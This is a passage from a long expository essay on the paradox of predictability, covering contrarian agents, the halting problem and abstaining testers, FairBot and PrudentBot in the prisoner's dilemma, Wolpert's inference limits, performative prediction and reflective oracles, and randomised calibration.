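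Lewis and Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), attacked the premise of knowledge, which Scriven had granted to both sides. The predictor and the contrarian each have to work through the other's calculations, so the time each needs depends on how much the other has. Suppose, for simplicity, that each needs one step more than the other takes. If the contrarian takes 1,000 steps, the predictor can finish in 1,001, but then the contrarian needs 1,002. Either one can finish if given enough extra time, but contrary to Scriven's assumption, they can't both finish, because if the predictor has p steps and the contrarian has c, p ≥ c + 1 and c ≥ p + 1 can't both hold.

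Rummens and Cuypers reply that the paradox doesn't depend on speed. A predictor that could wait until the last instant might be right merely because the voter had no time left to react, which would hardly count as predicting. They therefore require the announcement to come early enough for him to respond, and then no amount of computing power helps the predictor. This is correct for an announced prediction, since a contrarian who has heard "0" needs only a single step to choose 1. But in Scriven's version nobody tells the contrarian the prediction, and he has to reconstruct it himself. Lewis and Richardson's objection still holds there, so he can't count on defeating a silent predictor by calculation alone.

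### Predictions that only onlookers should accept

The brain researcher Donald MacKay approached the problem from the agent's side in *On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice* (1960). Suppose a man's brain works deterministically, and an observer who knows its full state tells some onlookers what he will choose. The onlookers should accept the prediction, but it is based on the state of the man's brain before he hears it. If he came to believe it, his brain state would change, and the prediction might no longer be correct.

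The observer could try to allow for this by looking for a self-consistent prediction. MacKay answered that the man would still not be wrong to disbelieve it, because the prediction is correct only if he believes it. In the crop market, if growers ignored the economist's announcement of 100 and went on expecting 80, the price would be 110, so they would be right not to believe her.

MacKay concluded that a choice remains "logically indeterminate" until the agent makes it, even if his brain is a deterministic machine. As Rummens and Cuypers explain, he counted a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not the agent heard or believed it. They object to this standard because hearing a prediction can be one of the causes of what a person does, so there is no reason to expect the same action with and without it. MacKay's standard would also mean that no statement about a future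 human action is true or false, even one that nobody ever hears.

The objection seems right about truth, but it does not refute MacKay's point about acceptance. MacKay granted determinism and the observer's knowledge but denied that there must be one prediction that everyone, including the agent, ought to accept. Onlookers who know that the contrarian will hear "0" can correctly expect him to vote 1, but if they tell him so, he will vote 0.

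### The reader of a book about his own life

In *Actions, Predictions and Books of Life* (1968), Alvin Goldman questioned how widely the premise of contrariness applies. He suggested that a deterministic world could contain a "book of life" that correctly tells a man's whole life story, and that the man could read it without making it false. A contrarian would falsify the book at the first opportunity, but a reader who is not a contrarian might read that he will have eggs for breakfast and find that he wants some.

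Rummens and Cuypers accept that such a book is possible, but they call it a "quirky exception". Every entry that the man reads in time to react to it has to be self-consistent, and they say that the equation for this generally has no solution. That is too pessimistic. For a question with two answers there are four possible reactions: always choose 0, always choose 1, do what the book predicts, or do the opposite. Only the last has no solution. With n possible answers there are nⁿ reactions, of which (n − 1)ⁿ have no solution, so the share without one is

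(1 − 1/n)ⁿ.

Of all the ways a person could react to the possible predictions, the share that leaves no prediction correct is 25% for two possible answers and about 35% for ten, and it never reaches 37%. This count doesn't measure how often people react in each way, but it gives no reason to expect that most reactions rule out a correct prediction.

The length of the book is a bigger problem, because a single entry that the reader defies makes the book false. Its author could leave that entry blank, but she would have to work out what the reader does when he reaches the blank and write the later entries accordingly. The book would then be free of errors but incomplete. In the terms used for forecasters, she would be a sound but not a total predictor.

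### Predictors inside and outside the world

Rummens and Cuypers accept all four premises but deny that determinism implies that someone inside the world can predict what will happen. They compare an *external* predictor, which is outside the world and can't affect it, with an *embedded* predictor, which is part of the world.

The initial state U₀ fixes both the embedded predictor's printout P and the vote A, so P = g(U₀) and A = h(U₀) for some functions g and h. An external predictor's prediction P* isn't an event in the world, so it can take whatever value A has and always satisfy P* = A. The embedded predictor has to satisfy P = A, but the first two equations already determine P and A, so this third equation may or may not hold.

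Counting equations shows only that determinism doesn't guarantee an embedded predictor's success. It doesn't show that such predictors fail, since the equation does hold for an eclipse. The equation can't hold for a contrarian, because he votes the opposite of P.

A predictor inside the universe can avoid this problem by keeping its forecast from the agent, as when a neighbour forecasts a vote and doesn't tell the voter. Ismael, in *The Open Universe*, gives the example of a computer that has to say whether the answer it is about to display is "no". It can't answer correctly, but any other computer could, and so could the same computer at any other time. The problem depends on whether the forecast can affect what it predicts. In *The Roots of the Paradox of Predictability*, a later reply to the philosopher Victor Gijsbers, Rummens (2022) admits that the powers of an external predictor are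 hard to define, and says that this is probably a good reason to drop the concept.

### Whether the predictor could know enough

Ismael rejects the premise of knowledge. She argues that determinism, properly understood, doesn't imply that anything inside the world could know enough to predict all of the future.

In Newton's physics, a list of all the particles a predictor has found doesn't entail what happens next, because a particle missing from the list could exert a force. The predictor would also have to know that nothing else exists, and no collection of local observations entails that. Relativity adds another limit, because no influence travels faster than light. Suppose the predictor makes its announcement at noon and the box flashes at 12:10. Light takes about eight minutes to reach the Earth from the Sun, so a solar flare at 11:55 could affect the box at 12:03, but nobody on Earth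 could have known about it at noon. The later event always depends on a wider region of the past than the predictor could have observed.

This doesn't explain the failure with the box, though it may be a good reason to doubt that Laplace's intelligence could exist inside the world. Predicting a shielded box with two lights takes very little knowledge. A child who sees someone type "red" can say that the green light will flash. In the second half of her argument, Ismael explains that the predictor has to know the box's input, but the input is its own prediction, so it would have to predict what it is going to predict. She calls this effect *interference*, and in a later article, *Author Response to Commentaries* (Ismael 2025), she distinguishes it from a measurement that disturbs its object. If air escapes while someone connects a gauge to a bicycle tyre, the reading is wrong, but the tyre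 had a definite pressure beforehand. With interference, there is no such prior fact for the forecast to match, because the event it describes depends on the forecast.

Garrett and Joaquin (2021), in *Ismael on the Paradox of Predictability*, think we need not deny that an all-knowing predictor could exist. Suppose someone claims to have correctly predicted that you will eat eggs for breakfast tomorrow, and adds that you will choose not to once you hear this. The claim contradicts itself, but no one would conclude that correct predictions about breakfast are impossible. The contradiction does not depend on determinism, since it would also arise for a being that received its information directly from the future. On this view, each premise may be true in some possible world, but there is no world in which a predictor announces a correct prediction to an agent who successfully does the opposite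 of whatever is announced.

Dorst, in *Laws, Melodies, and the Paradox of Predictability*, agrees that the combination is impossible but wants an explanation, just as mathematicians prefer a proof that shows why a theorem is true. Dorst also objects that Ismael's limits on knowledge are irrelevant, because a predictor could guess the state of the world correctly by luck. For example, a scientist, Avi, guesses the laws and the total state of the world at some past time. Her colleague Trey builds a contrarian box, calculates from her guess which light it will flash, and feeds the result into the box. The box flashes the other light. If Trey made no mistake, Avi's guess must have been false, and any revision of it would have been false too.

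Dorst finds it mysterious that a device built later could spoil a guess about the past, and proposes a solution from *Humeanism*, the view that the laws of nature are only summaries of everything that ever happens. On this view, what the box does helps to determine the laws, and Avi can't guess laws that aren't settled yet. By Dorst's account, the solution works only if the future doesn't yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with relativity.

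A simpler explanation is that, in a deterministic world, the past state Avi is guessing already fixes whether Trey will build the box and what he will feed it, so Trey's plans are evidence about that state. Avi's guess can also be correct, in which case Trey will fail. To derive the colour of the light, Trey has to derive what he will feed into the box, which is the result he is still trying to calculate. He may make a mistake or never finish. The guess seems bound to be wrong only because the story stipulates that he finishes without error.

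None of this threatens determinism. *Free Will and the Paradox of Predictability* (2024) argues further that the paradox has no implications for the predictability of deterministic systems. That is true of a system that never hears the prediction. On free will, Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, uses Scriven's argument to show that a person in a deterministic world can adopt a policy of defying every prediction he hears. Rummens and Cuypers describe this as "take-it-or-leave-it control" over such predictions, which people may use selectively, for example to defy a forecaster who is trying to manipulate them. But they warn against equating freedom with unpredictability. A machine that always defies predictions is not free in any meaningful sense, and a man who has good reasons to help his neighbour mend a shed is no less free because someone predicted he would.

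### Knowing the answer and keeping quiet

The premise of contrariness covers only a voter who has learned the prediction. It doesn't specify how he votes when he hears none. Suppose he would then vote 1. Like the epidemic forecaster with her sealed envelope, a predictor with this information can store "1" in its memory, print "no forecast", and be right. Rummens (2022) grants that such a stored prediction would be both physical and correct, and that the predictor could not reveal it without making it false.

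A refusal counts as a failure to predict if a predictor is required to answer every question. But a predictor that refuses may still know exactly what the voter will do. The argument therefore rules out a predictor that correctly answers every question aloud in front of the person the answer is about. It doesn't show that the vote is undetermined, or that nobody can know it in advance.

The refusal also need not reveal a prediction that the voter could defy. The bank analyst's silence was revealing only because she published figures for healthy banks. If the predictor makes no forecast about any contrarian, whichever way he is going to vote, the voter learns only that it has classified him as a contrarian.

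The most serious objection to this defence is that a silent prediction is also a physical event. Gravity and electromagnetism have unlimited range, as Rummens and Cuypers point out, so a memory that stores "1" affects its surroundings slightly differently from one that stores "0". Preventing this would take what Karl Popper called a "one-way membrane", which lets information in but not out, and no such membrane can exist. If the contrarian can read the difference, he votes 0 when the memory contains "1" and 1 when it contains "0", so any stored prediction is wrong even if the predictor stays silent. The predictor could then avoid error only by reaching no conclusion. Even that would be difficult, because if it works out that he votes 1 when its memory is empty, its memory is no longer empty.

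A predictor can also reveal its prediction by acting on it. Rummens (2022) notes that any dealings with the agent that draw on the prediction may lead him to discover it. For example, if the predictor bets heavily on a vote of 1, the odds will shift, and the voter can see the change.

How much the objection proves depends on what the contrarian can detect. A trace of the forecast has to reach him before he acts, and he has to be able to pick it out and interpret it. Suppose the predictor writes its forecast in a microgram of ink, one metre from a freely floating detector. In an hour, the ink's gravity would move the detector by less than a hundredth of the width of an atom, and the difference in movement between a "0" and a "1" would be smaller still. Rummens and Cuypers say that we can ignore such effects when we predict the orbit of Jupiter. They could reply that they are discussing what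 is possible in principle, and that they have already allowed the predictor unlimited precision. But allowing the contrarian the same precision is a further assumption that isn't among the original four premises.

Distance can block direct traces completely. Suppose that the man votes at noon, and that a predictor two light-hours away writes down its forecast at 11 o'clock by his clock. No trace of the writing can reach him before 1 o'clock. The predictor can have observed him as he was at 9 o'clock, which is enough if nothing unforeseen disturbs him during the morning. (For some observers moving at more than half the speed of light, the vote would come before the forecast, so a purist might refuse to call it a prediction.)

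A contrarian can defy even a distant predictor if, like Scriven's, he works out the forecast from what he knows of the predictor's past. Rummens and Cuypers emphasise that a shared history can link a vote to a prediction as effectively as an announcement can. But this contrarian has to out-calculate a predictor that is calculating what he will do, so Lewis and Richardson's objection applies again. He may still succeed against a predictor that is slower or doesn't take his calculations into account. If he runs a copy of the predictor's program while the predictor simulates him, each calculation contains the other, and both may run forever.

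## Algorithms that are never wrong but must sometimes give no answer

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly predict, in every case, whether a calculation will ever finish. His proof uses a program that does the opposite of what is predicted about it. With a small change, the proof also shows that a predictor that is never wrong must sometimes decline to answer.

### The halting problem

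A program *halts* if it stops after a finite number of steps. A program that counts up from 1 and stops at the first multiple of 7 halts, while one that stops at the first negative number runs forever. Other cases are harder to decide. Suppose a program searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and stops if it finds one. It halts only if Goldbach's conjecture, which has been open since 1742, is false.

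The halting problem is to write a program that reads the text of any program and correctly reports whether that program halts. Running that program is not enough, because a program that has run for a year may still halt later.

Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, studies programs that test whether other programs halt. A *three-way tester* always ends with "yes", "no" or "I don't know". Its "yes" and "no" are always correct, and "I don't know" is an abstention. A tester that always replies "I don't know" qualifies but is useless. A better one takes a program n characters long and simulates it for up to 9^(9^n) steps. If the program stops within that time, the tester replies "yes". If the program returns to an exact earlier state, it will loop forever, so the tester replies "no". Otherwise, it replies "I don't know".

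### The program D

Let P be any sound program that always replies "halts", "runs forever" or "no answer". From P, anyone can build a program D that does the following:

1. Write out D's own text.
2. Run P on that text.
3. If P replies "halts", loop forever. If P replies "runs forever" or "no answer", halt.

Step 1 is possible, though it may look circular, because a program can contain instructions for reproducing its own text. The same trick works in English: *Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"* Anyone who follows this instruction writes out the whole instruction again.

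| P's reply about D | What D then does | Is the reply correct? |
|---|---|---|
| "halts" | Runs forever | No |
| "runs forever" | Halts | No |
| "no answer" | Halts | It makes no claim |

P is sound, so it can't give either of the first two replies. P always replies, so it must reply "no answer". By step 3, D then halts.

When P is the simulating tester, this looks like a timeout. The tester simulates D up to its limit, but D can't finish within that limit because it has to wait for its own copy of the tester to finish the same simulation. The tester returns "I don't know", and D halts shortly afterwards. A user can't tell from that output alone whether the program was built to contradict the tester or is merely slow.

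D is a more effective contrarian than the voter who waits to hear a prediction. A predictor could be right about the voter by keeping its forecast secret. Secrecy doesn't help P, because D runs its own copy of P, and a deterministic program gives the same reply to the same text wherever it runs. (Reflective oracles, hypothetical devices that answer some questions at random, avoid this trap because they aren't deterministic.) D also doesn't face the race against time that Lewis and Richardson described. P has to reply after some finite number of steps, and D has no deadline, so it can always wait for the reply.

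The builder of D also chooses what D does when P gives no answer. If D looped in that case instead of halting, P would still have to abstain, but D would run forever. Valmari uses both versions to show that a tester must abstain on some programs that halt and on some that don't.

The argument depends on P always replying. If P could run forever instead of abstaining, D would run forever too, waiting for a reply. Such a P could answer correctly about every program that halts, by simulating each one until it stops. But while P was running, a user couldn't tell whether it would ever answer.

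### Why every sound algorithm can be improved

P can't reply "halts" about D, but we know that D halts, because we know that P is sound and always replies. Running D would confirm this. We can build this knowledge into a new program, P₂, which replies "halts" if the text is D and otherwise gives P's reply. P₂ is sound and answers one more question than P. D can't make P₂ wrong, because D contains a copy of P, not P₂. But we can construct a program D₂ from P₂ in the same way, and P₂ must abstain on it. A third program, P₃, can answer correctly about D₂ but must abstain on D₃, and so on. Valmari concludes that every tester fails on infinitely many programs, but no single program makes every tester fail.

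It follows that no sound algorithm answers every question. There is also no sound algorithm that answers the most questions possible, because each one can be improved to answer more. The forecaster who abstains only when no self-consistent prediction exists answers as many questions as any sound predictor could, because she already knows the whole reaction function. An algorithm has to work out what other programs will do, and there is always another algorithm that works out more.

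A sound tester also can't abstain only on questions that no algorithm can answer, because there are no such questions and D forces the tester to abstain at least once. For any single program, either "halts" or "runs forever" is correct, and a tester with the correct reply built in for that one program would be sound. We don't always know which reply to build in, however. For the program that tests Goldbach's conjecture, we would have to settle the conjecture first.

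Covering every program up to a greater length also requires a longer predictor. Suppose that P never abstains on a program of n characters or fewer. Let Q be a program that goes through all texts in order of length, runs P on each, simulates every program that P reports as halting, and stops at P's first "no answer". Q stops because P must abstain somewhere. By then Q has simulated every halting program of up to n characters, so it runs for longer than any of them and must itself have more than n characters. Everything in Q except P has a fixed length, so P must have at least n characters minus some constant.

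The share of questions on which a sound predictor must abstain depends on the programming language. Valmari imagines a language called SpaciousC++, in which a program runs normally only if the first half of its text is blank and otherwise halts at once. One can translate any C++ program into it, but few long texts have a blank first half, so a tester can answer almost every question just by checking for one. In some other languages, each program's obvious equivalents make up at least a fixed share of all programs of any large size. A modified D can run P on each of its own equivalents in turn and do the opposite of the first definite reply. P then has to abstain on all of them, so its share of abstentions can't shrink to zero as programs get longer. Valmari could not determine whether C++ is a language of this kind.

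A machine that may abstain can be infallible and still answer a great many questions, though never all of them. Turing's remark in a 1947 lecture that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent" (cited in Today in Science History's *Alan M. Turing Quotes*) is therefore too strong for such a machine if taken literally.

### Players who predict each other

Players in a game often need to predict opponents who are trying to predict them. In *Modeling Rational Players*, Binmore (1987) examined the foundations of game theory and considered players that are computing machines. They could begin by exchanging their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs. He added that a rational player should be able to exploit bad play, so it can't assume that every opponent reasons as it does (quoted in Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014, *Robust Cooperation in the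 Prisoner's Dilemma*).

No machine can be perfectly rational in the sense of making the best reply to every possible opponent. Suppose two players each show heads or tails, and the first wins if the coins match. Let the first player be a deterministic machine X that always makes a move. The second player, Y, is a machine that runs X with Y's own program as input and shows the opposite side, whoever its actual opponent is. X therefore loses to Y. But Y always shows the same side, so a trivial machine that always shows that side would have beaten it.

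The forum post *A Decision Theory Can Be Rational or Computable, but Not Both* draws a similar conclusion from the halting problem. In its example, an agent chooses YES or NO and is paid more for correctly answering whether some program halts. An agent that always made the best choice would solve the halting problem, so no program can be such an agent. This is a very demanding idea of rationality, since few people would call a gambler irrational for failing to settle Goldbach's conjecture before betting on it.

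X still has to show a coin even if it refuses to predict Y, so a player that may abstain from predicting needs a default move. Barasz and colleagues study machines of this kind in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

*FairBot* reads its opponent's program and searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic (PA) that the opponent will cooperate with it. PA is a standard set of axioms for whole numbers that can also express statements about programs. FairBot cooperates if such a proof exists and defects otherwise. A version that could run on a real computer checks all proofs up to some maximum length and defects if none of them shows that the opponent will cooperate.

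**FairBot against FairBot.** If the two machines simulated each other, neither would finish. Because they search for proofs instead, the match has a definite result, which follows from a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955:

*If PA proves "if S has a proof, then S is true", then PA proves S.*

Let A be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the second does. The argument then runs as follows:

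1. If A has a proof, the second FairBot cooperates, so B is true. If B has a proof, the first FairBot cooperates, so A is true. PA can prove both of these conditionals from the text of the programs.
2. PA can therefore prove that if "A and B" has a proof, then "A and B" is true.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Both machines find the proof they need, and they cooperate. Löb's theorem shows that if PA is consistent, it can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. This is surprising because the quoted sentence seems to claim only that proofs are reliable. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) extends the theorem to agents that can search only a limited number of proofs.

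When FairBot plays DefectBot, it searches for a proof in PA that DefectBot cooperates. DefectBot always defects, and PA can prove this, so if PA is consistent, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation and defects by default. We can predict this, but PA can't prove it. An inconsistent system proves everything, so proving that a particular proof doesn't exist would amount to proving PA consistent, which Gödel showed PA can't do unless it is inconsistent. PA+1, which adds the axiom that PA is consistent, can prove that FairBot defects. But PA+1 can't prove its own consistency, which takes PA+2, and so on, much as each predictor in the series P, P₂, P₃ can't answer some question that the next one can.

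Barasz and colleagues use this difference to build *PrudentBot*. It cooperates if PA proves that its opponent will cooperate with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent would defect against DefectBot. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with itself, but defects against a machine that cooperates with everyone. If it used PA for both checks, it couldn't cooperate even with itself.

FairBot defects when it finds no proof that its opponent will cooperate, but this default is not a prediction that the opponent will defect. Consider a contrarian opponent that cooperates exactly when FairBot defects. A proof that the contrarian cooperates would make FairBot cooperate. The contrarian would then defect, so the proof's conclusion would be false. Assuming that PA proves only truths, no such proof exists, so FairBot defects and the contrarian cooperates. As with D, the predictor could not have given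 the true answer without making it false. FairBot happens to get the highest payoff, 3, although it made no prediction.

### Limits that do not depend on computation

In *Physical limits of inference*, Wolpert (2007) shows that there are limits on what any device can infer, whatever the laws of physics and even if the device can solve the halting problem. In each possible history of the universe, a device has a *setup*, which can include a question and any amount of data, and a *conclusion*, which is yes or no. The device can *infer* a quantity if, for every question of the form "Does the quantity have this value?", there is a setup such that the conclusion is correct in every history with that setup.

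No device can infer its own conclusion, for the same reason that Ismael's computer couldn't correctly report whether the answer it was about to display was "no". Wolpert also restates this problem as a question about the future. In a deterministic, classical universe, each possible state at noon today in which the device displays "yes" leads to a particular state a year later. H is the set of all those later states, and the question is whether the universe will be outside H a year from noon today. The universe will be inside H if the device displays "yes" at noon and outside H if it displays "no", so either answer is wrong, even if someone has stored the correct answer in the device's memory.

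Two devices can't both infer each other's conclusions if every setup of one can occur with every setup of the other. If they could, some setup of the first would guarantee that its conclusion matched the second's, and some setup of the second would guarantee that its conclusion was the opposite of the first's. In a history with both setups, the two conclusions would be both the same and opposite, which is impossible.

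*Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) adds that such limits hold even if the universe has only finitely many possible states. Turing's result, by contrast, depends on there being infinitely many programs, because a table could list which programs halt if there were only finitely many.

Wolpert's devices always conclude yes or no, so his result shows that they can't always be right, not that they have to abstain. If a device could also conclude "no answer", it could abstain when asked whether its conclusion was "no". The correct answer would then be no, since the device didn't conclude "no", and another device could give that answer. Wolpert proves that every quantity can be inferred by some device, just as no program defeats every tester. He acknowledges that these limits often don't matter in practice, because people usually want to predict particular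 quantities.

### Learning how an audience reacts

D's builder has P's full text, but a forecaster can rarely read the program her audience follows, so she has to learn from experience how it reacts. Michael's *Introspective Forecasting* (2015) studies a learner that observes a situation, announces a label from a finite list and sees what follows. Each situation has its own reaction function. The highest accuracy a forecaster can reach is the share of situations in which at least one label is self-consistent.

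Learning is harder than usual because the right forecast can't be inferred from a failed one. If the learner announces "A will win" and B wins, announcing "B will win" might have failed too. Michael's learner therefore announces labels at random during training, much as a clinical trial randomly assigns treatments. It uses the results to learn how the situation and the announcement together affect the outcome. Given a new situation, it checks each label in turn and announces the first one predicted to come true if announced. If it finds none, it can output a special symbol or any label at all. Michael's accuracy measure scores these the same, because every label is wrong when none is self-consistent.

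Suppose there are ten labels and 80% of situations have a self-consistent one. In at least 8% of trials, a label announced at random will be the one the finished forecaster should use. All the learner's mistakes could fall within those trials, so to keep its error rate there to 5%, it has to learn the audience's reactions well enough to be wrong in at most 0.4% of all trials. Unless the labels have some structure that the learner can use, training time must grow at least in proportion to the number of labels, since any of them could be the only self-consistent one.

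Michael proves that if the learner can learn the laws governing the situations from examples, this method will, with high probability, come within any chosen margin of the best possible accuracy. The predictor is still not guaranteed to be sound, because it may misjudge the reaction and announce a label that turns out wrong, or abstain when a correct label exists. The training could also do harm, for example if a central bank had to make random announcements about which banks will fail.

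### Correct answers that are too hard to find

Testing every label is practical when there are ten labels, but testing every possible forecast is not when a forecast has a hundred parts. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, study how hard it is to find a *stable* model, one that is still the best fit to the data that result from using it. Such models exist under mild assumptions. The obvious way to look for one is to publish a model, collect the data that result, fit a new model to them, and repeat.

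The economist did this when she kept correcting her price forecast. Whether it works depends on ρ, which measures how strongly the data respond to the model and the model to the data. If ρ is below 1, each round brings the model closer to a stable one. Her corrections approached 100 in the first crop market, where ρ is 1/2, but moved away in the second, where ρ is 2.

With a single price, she can still solve the equation p = 300 − 2p directly. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that with many parts, even finding an approximately stable model is *PPAD-complete* when ρ is allowed to be only slightly above 1. The problem becomes this hard at values of ρ closer to 1 as the required precision increases.

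*A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (2011) explains that PPAD stands for "polynomial parity argument on a directed graph". It is a class of problems that one can translate efficiently into a puzzle called *End of the Line*. One can picture the puzzle as a finite building where one-way corridors connect the rooms, and each room has at most one entrance and at most one exit. You start in a room with an exit but no entrance. If you keep walking, you must eventually reach a dead end, because the building is finite and you can never return to an earlier room. Returning would require a second entrance to a room, or an entrance to the first room, and neither exists. The goal is to find a dead end, or another room where a path starts.

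*Tarski's Theorem, Supermodular Games, and the Complexity of Equilibria* (2019) gives the formal version, in which two small circuits calculate the next and previous rooms from a room's number. If the numbers have 100 binary digits, the building has about 10³⁰ rooms, and walking through all of them at a billion rooms a second would take thousands of times the age of the universe. As with Brouwer's theorem, a solution certainly exists, but knowing this doesn't help anyone find it.

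A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to this class and is as hard as any problem in it. Another example is finding a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. No known algorithm solves every case of these problems quickly, though nobody has proved that none can. Anagnostides and colleagues also prove a limit that holds whether or not such an algorithm exists. An algorithm may need exponentially many tests if all it can do is try a model and find the best fit to the data that model produces.

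The difficulty remains even when the data shift linearly with the model and the forecaster minimises squared error. Without limits on the model's parameters, she could find a stable model by solving linear equations. With limits, the solution may lie at the edge of the range, as with the perverse donor. Each parameter may be at its lower limit, its upper limit or in between, which gives about 10¹⁹ combinations for 40 parameters. The forecaster could bring ρ below 1 by making the model respond less strongly to the data, but Anagnostides and colleagues warn that this may remove the meaningful stable models.

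A forecaster who must never be wrong can justifiably abstain if the problem is too hard to solve by her deadline. Stopping earlier may also be sensible. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, Halpern and Pass (2019) lower a player's payoff for the computation she uses, and by that standard a search is worth continuing only if its result is likely to justify the further computation. But PPAD-hardness does not justify abstaining without trying, because it concerns the hardest cases and a particular case may be easy.

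Abstaining because a search is too hard is closer to abstaining from ignorance than to the epidemic forecaster's abstention. A forecaster facing a hard search can truthfully say "I found no forecast that would hold", but in these problems she knows that one exists. More time or a hint might help her. If someone suggests a forecast, she can check it by working out how the audience would react to it, without searching through the rest. A hint could not help the epidemic forecaster because there is no forecast that would hold.

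## Random answers instead of silence

A predictor with no self-consistent answer can pick an answer at random instead of staying silent. This doesn't help against a contrarian voter who learns which answer was picked, because he will do the opposite. In other settings, mathematicians have proved that a predictor who may randomise always has a correct answer. But they define "correct" in different ways, and only some of those definitions are good enough for a predictor who would otherwise stay silent.

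### Oracles that sometimes toss a coin

In computer science, an *oracle* is a hypothetical device that a program can consult while it runs. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, define one that answers questions about programs that consult the same oracle. These programs may toss coins, so a program M that always ends by outputting 0 or 1 has some probability of outputting 1. The oracle takes questions of the form "Is M's probability of outputting 1 above p?" It is *reflective* if it meets two conditions for every such M and every fraction p:

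- If M outputs 1 with probability above p, the oracle always answers yes.
- If M outputs 1 with probability below p, the oracle always answers no.

If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, and it may choose at random, independently each time.

A contrarian program can ask the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then output 0 if the oracle answers yes and 1 if it answers no. Let q be the probability of a yes, so that the program outputs 1 with probability 1 − q. If q were below 1/2, the program would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would always have to answer yes and q would be 1. If q were above 1/2, the program would output 1 less than half the time, and q would have to be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so q must be 1/2, and the program outputs 1 half the time. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable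 Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that every reflective oracle has to treat this program in the same way. If the program asks about 90% instead of 1/2, the same reasoning shows that the oracle answers yes 10% of the time and the program outputs 1 the other 90%.

This works because random answers fill the gap that the diagonal of the unit square passed through in the threshold example, where the graph of R drops from 1 to 0. The contrarian program has the same graph, except that at exactly 1/2 the oracle may answer yes with any probability. This adds a vertical line, which the diagonal crosses at 1/2. Shizuo Kakutani extended Brouwer's theorem to graphs with such vertical stretches. Fallenstein and colleagues use an infinite-dimensional version of his theorem to prove that one oracle can satisfy the conditions for all programs at once.

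The oracle is never wrong about the probability that the program outputs 1. If "yes" means "at least 1/2" and "no" means "at most 1/2", both answers are true when the probability is exactly 1/2. But someone who took the oracle's "yes" as a prediction that the program will output 1 on that run would always be wrong, because the program outputs 0 whenever it receives "yes".

A reflective oracle need not be unique. If a program outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no, the oracle can answer yes always, half the time or never. The bank whose depositors followed the forecast had more than one self-consistent prediction for the same reason.

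Fallenstein and colleagues also apply their oracle to games. In the coin-matching game, every deterministic machine has an opponent that beats it. But two players who choose their best move by consulting the same reflective oracle play a Nash equilibrium, in which each shows heads half the time. Neither player has to simulate the other, so they avoid the regress of each simulating the other's simulation.

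Unlike the sound halting testers, a reflective oracle never abstains. It also answers questions about programs that may run forever, where the definition constrains its answers less. No ordinary program can replace it, but Wyeth and colleagues describe a reflective oracle that is *limit-computable*. This means that a program can produce a series of approximations that converge to the oracle's behaviour, but there is no way to tell how close the current one is. A user who needed an answer by a deadline would therefore have no guarantee that it matched the oracle's.

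### Calibration, and how an adversary prevents it

Nobody can look up the true probability of rain tomorrow, so people judge a weather forecaster by her record. She is *calibrated* if it rains on about 30% of the days she gives a 30% chance, and likewise for every other probability she uses.

Calibration is a modest standard. Foster and Hart (2023) consider a place where it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones is calibrated, but so is one who says 50% every day, even though her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

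A forecaster who follows a fixed rule can't guarantee even this much. In 1985 the statistician Philip Dawid gave an example in which it rains whenever the forecaster announces less than 50% and stays dry otherwise. This is the threshold example repeated every day, except at exactly 50%. For each figure she uses, the actual frequency of rain is either 100% or 0%, and the figure is off by at least 50 points. The adversary who controls the weather doesn't need to hear her forecasts, because he can calculate them if he knows her rule and the weather so far.

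A Bayesian forecaster starts with a set of beliefs (a *prior*) and updates them by the rules of probability. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, Oakes (1985) showed that no prior keeps her calibrated for every possible sequence of weather. Her prior and the past weather determine each forecast, so for any prior, some sequence leaves her forecasts miscalibrated.

### How randomising restores calibration

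A forecaster can make her forecasts harder to foresee by randomising them. Foster and Vohra, in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), treat forecasting as a game in which Nature picks the weather and the forecaster picks a method. Every method that does not randomise does badly for some weather, but a forecaster who randomises can bring her stated probabilities as close as she likes to the actual frequencies in the long run.

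A simple method of this kind uses only whole percentages. For each percentage, the forecaster keeps a tally of the number of rainy days that followed it minus the number it implied. Suppose the tally is +3 for 40% and −1 for 41%. She then announces 40% with probability 1/4 and 41% with probability 3/4, so the percentage with the larger error is less likely to be chosen.

If it rains, either the tally for 40% worsens by 0.6 or the tally for 41% improves by 0.59. Each change is weighted by its probability and by the size of the tally it affects, because an error matters more where the tally is already large. The expected damage is 1/4 × 3 × 0.6 = 0.45, and the expected repair is 3/4 × 1 × 0.59 ≈ 0.44. If it stays dry, the expected repair to the tally for 40% is 1/4 × 3 × 0.4 = 0.30, and the expected damage to the tally for 41% is 3/4 × 1 × 0.41 ≈ 0.31. Damage and repair nearly cancel in both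 cases, so Nature gains almost nothing by choosing rain or dry weather. The small difference comes from the one-point gap between the two forecasts, and a finer scale reduces it.

She can always find such a pair of neighbouring figures, or a figure whose tally is zero. Rain cannot fall less often than a 0% forecast predicts or more often than a 100% forecast predicts, so somewhere from 0% to 100% the tallies must reach zero or change from positive to negative.

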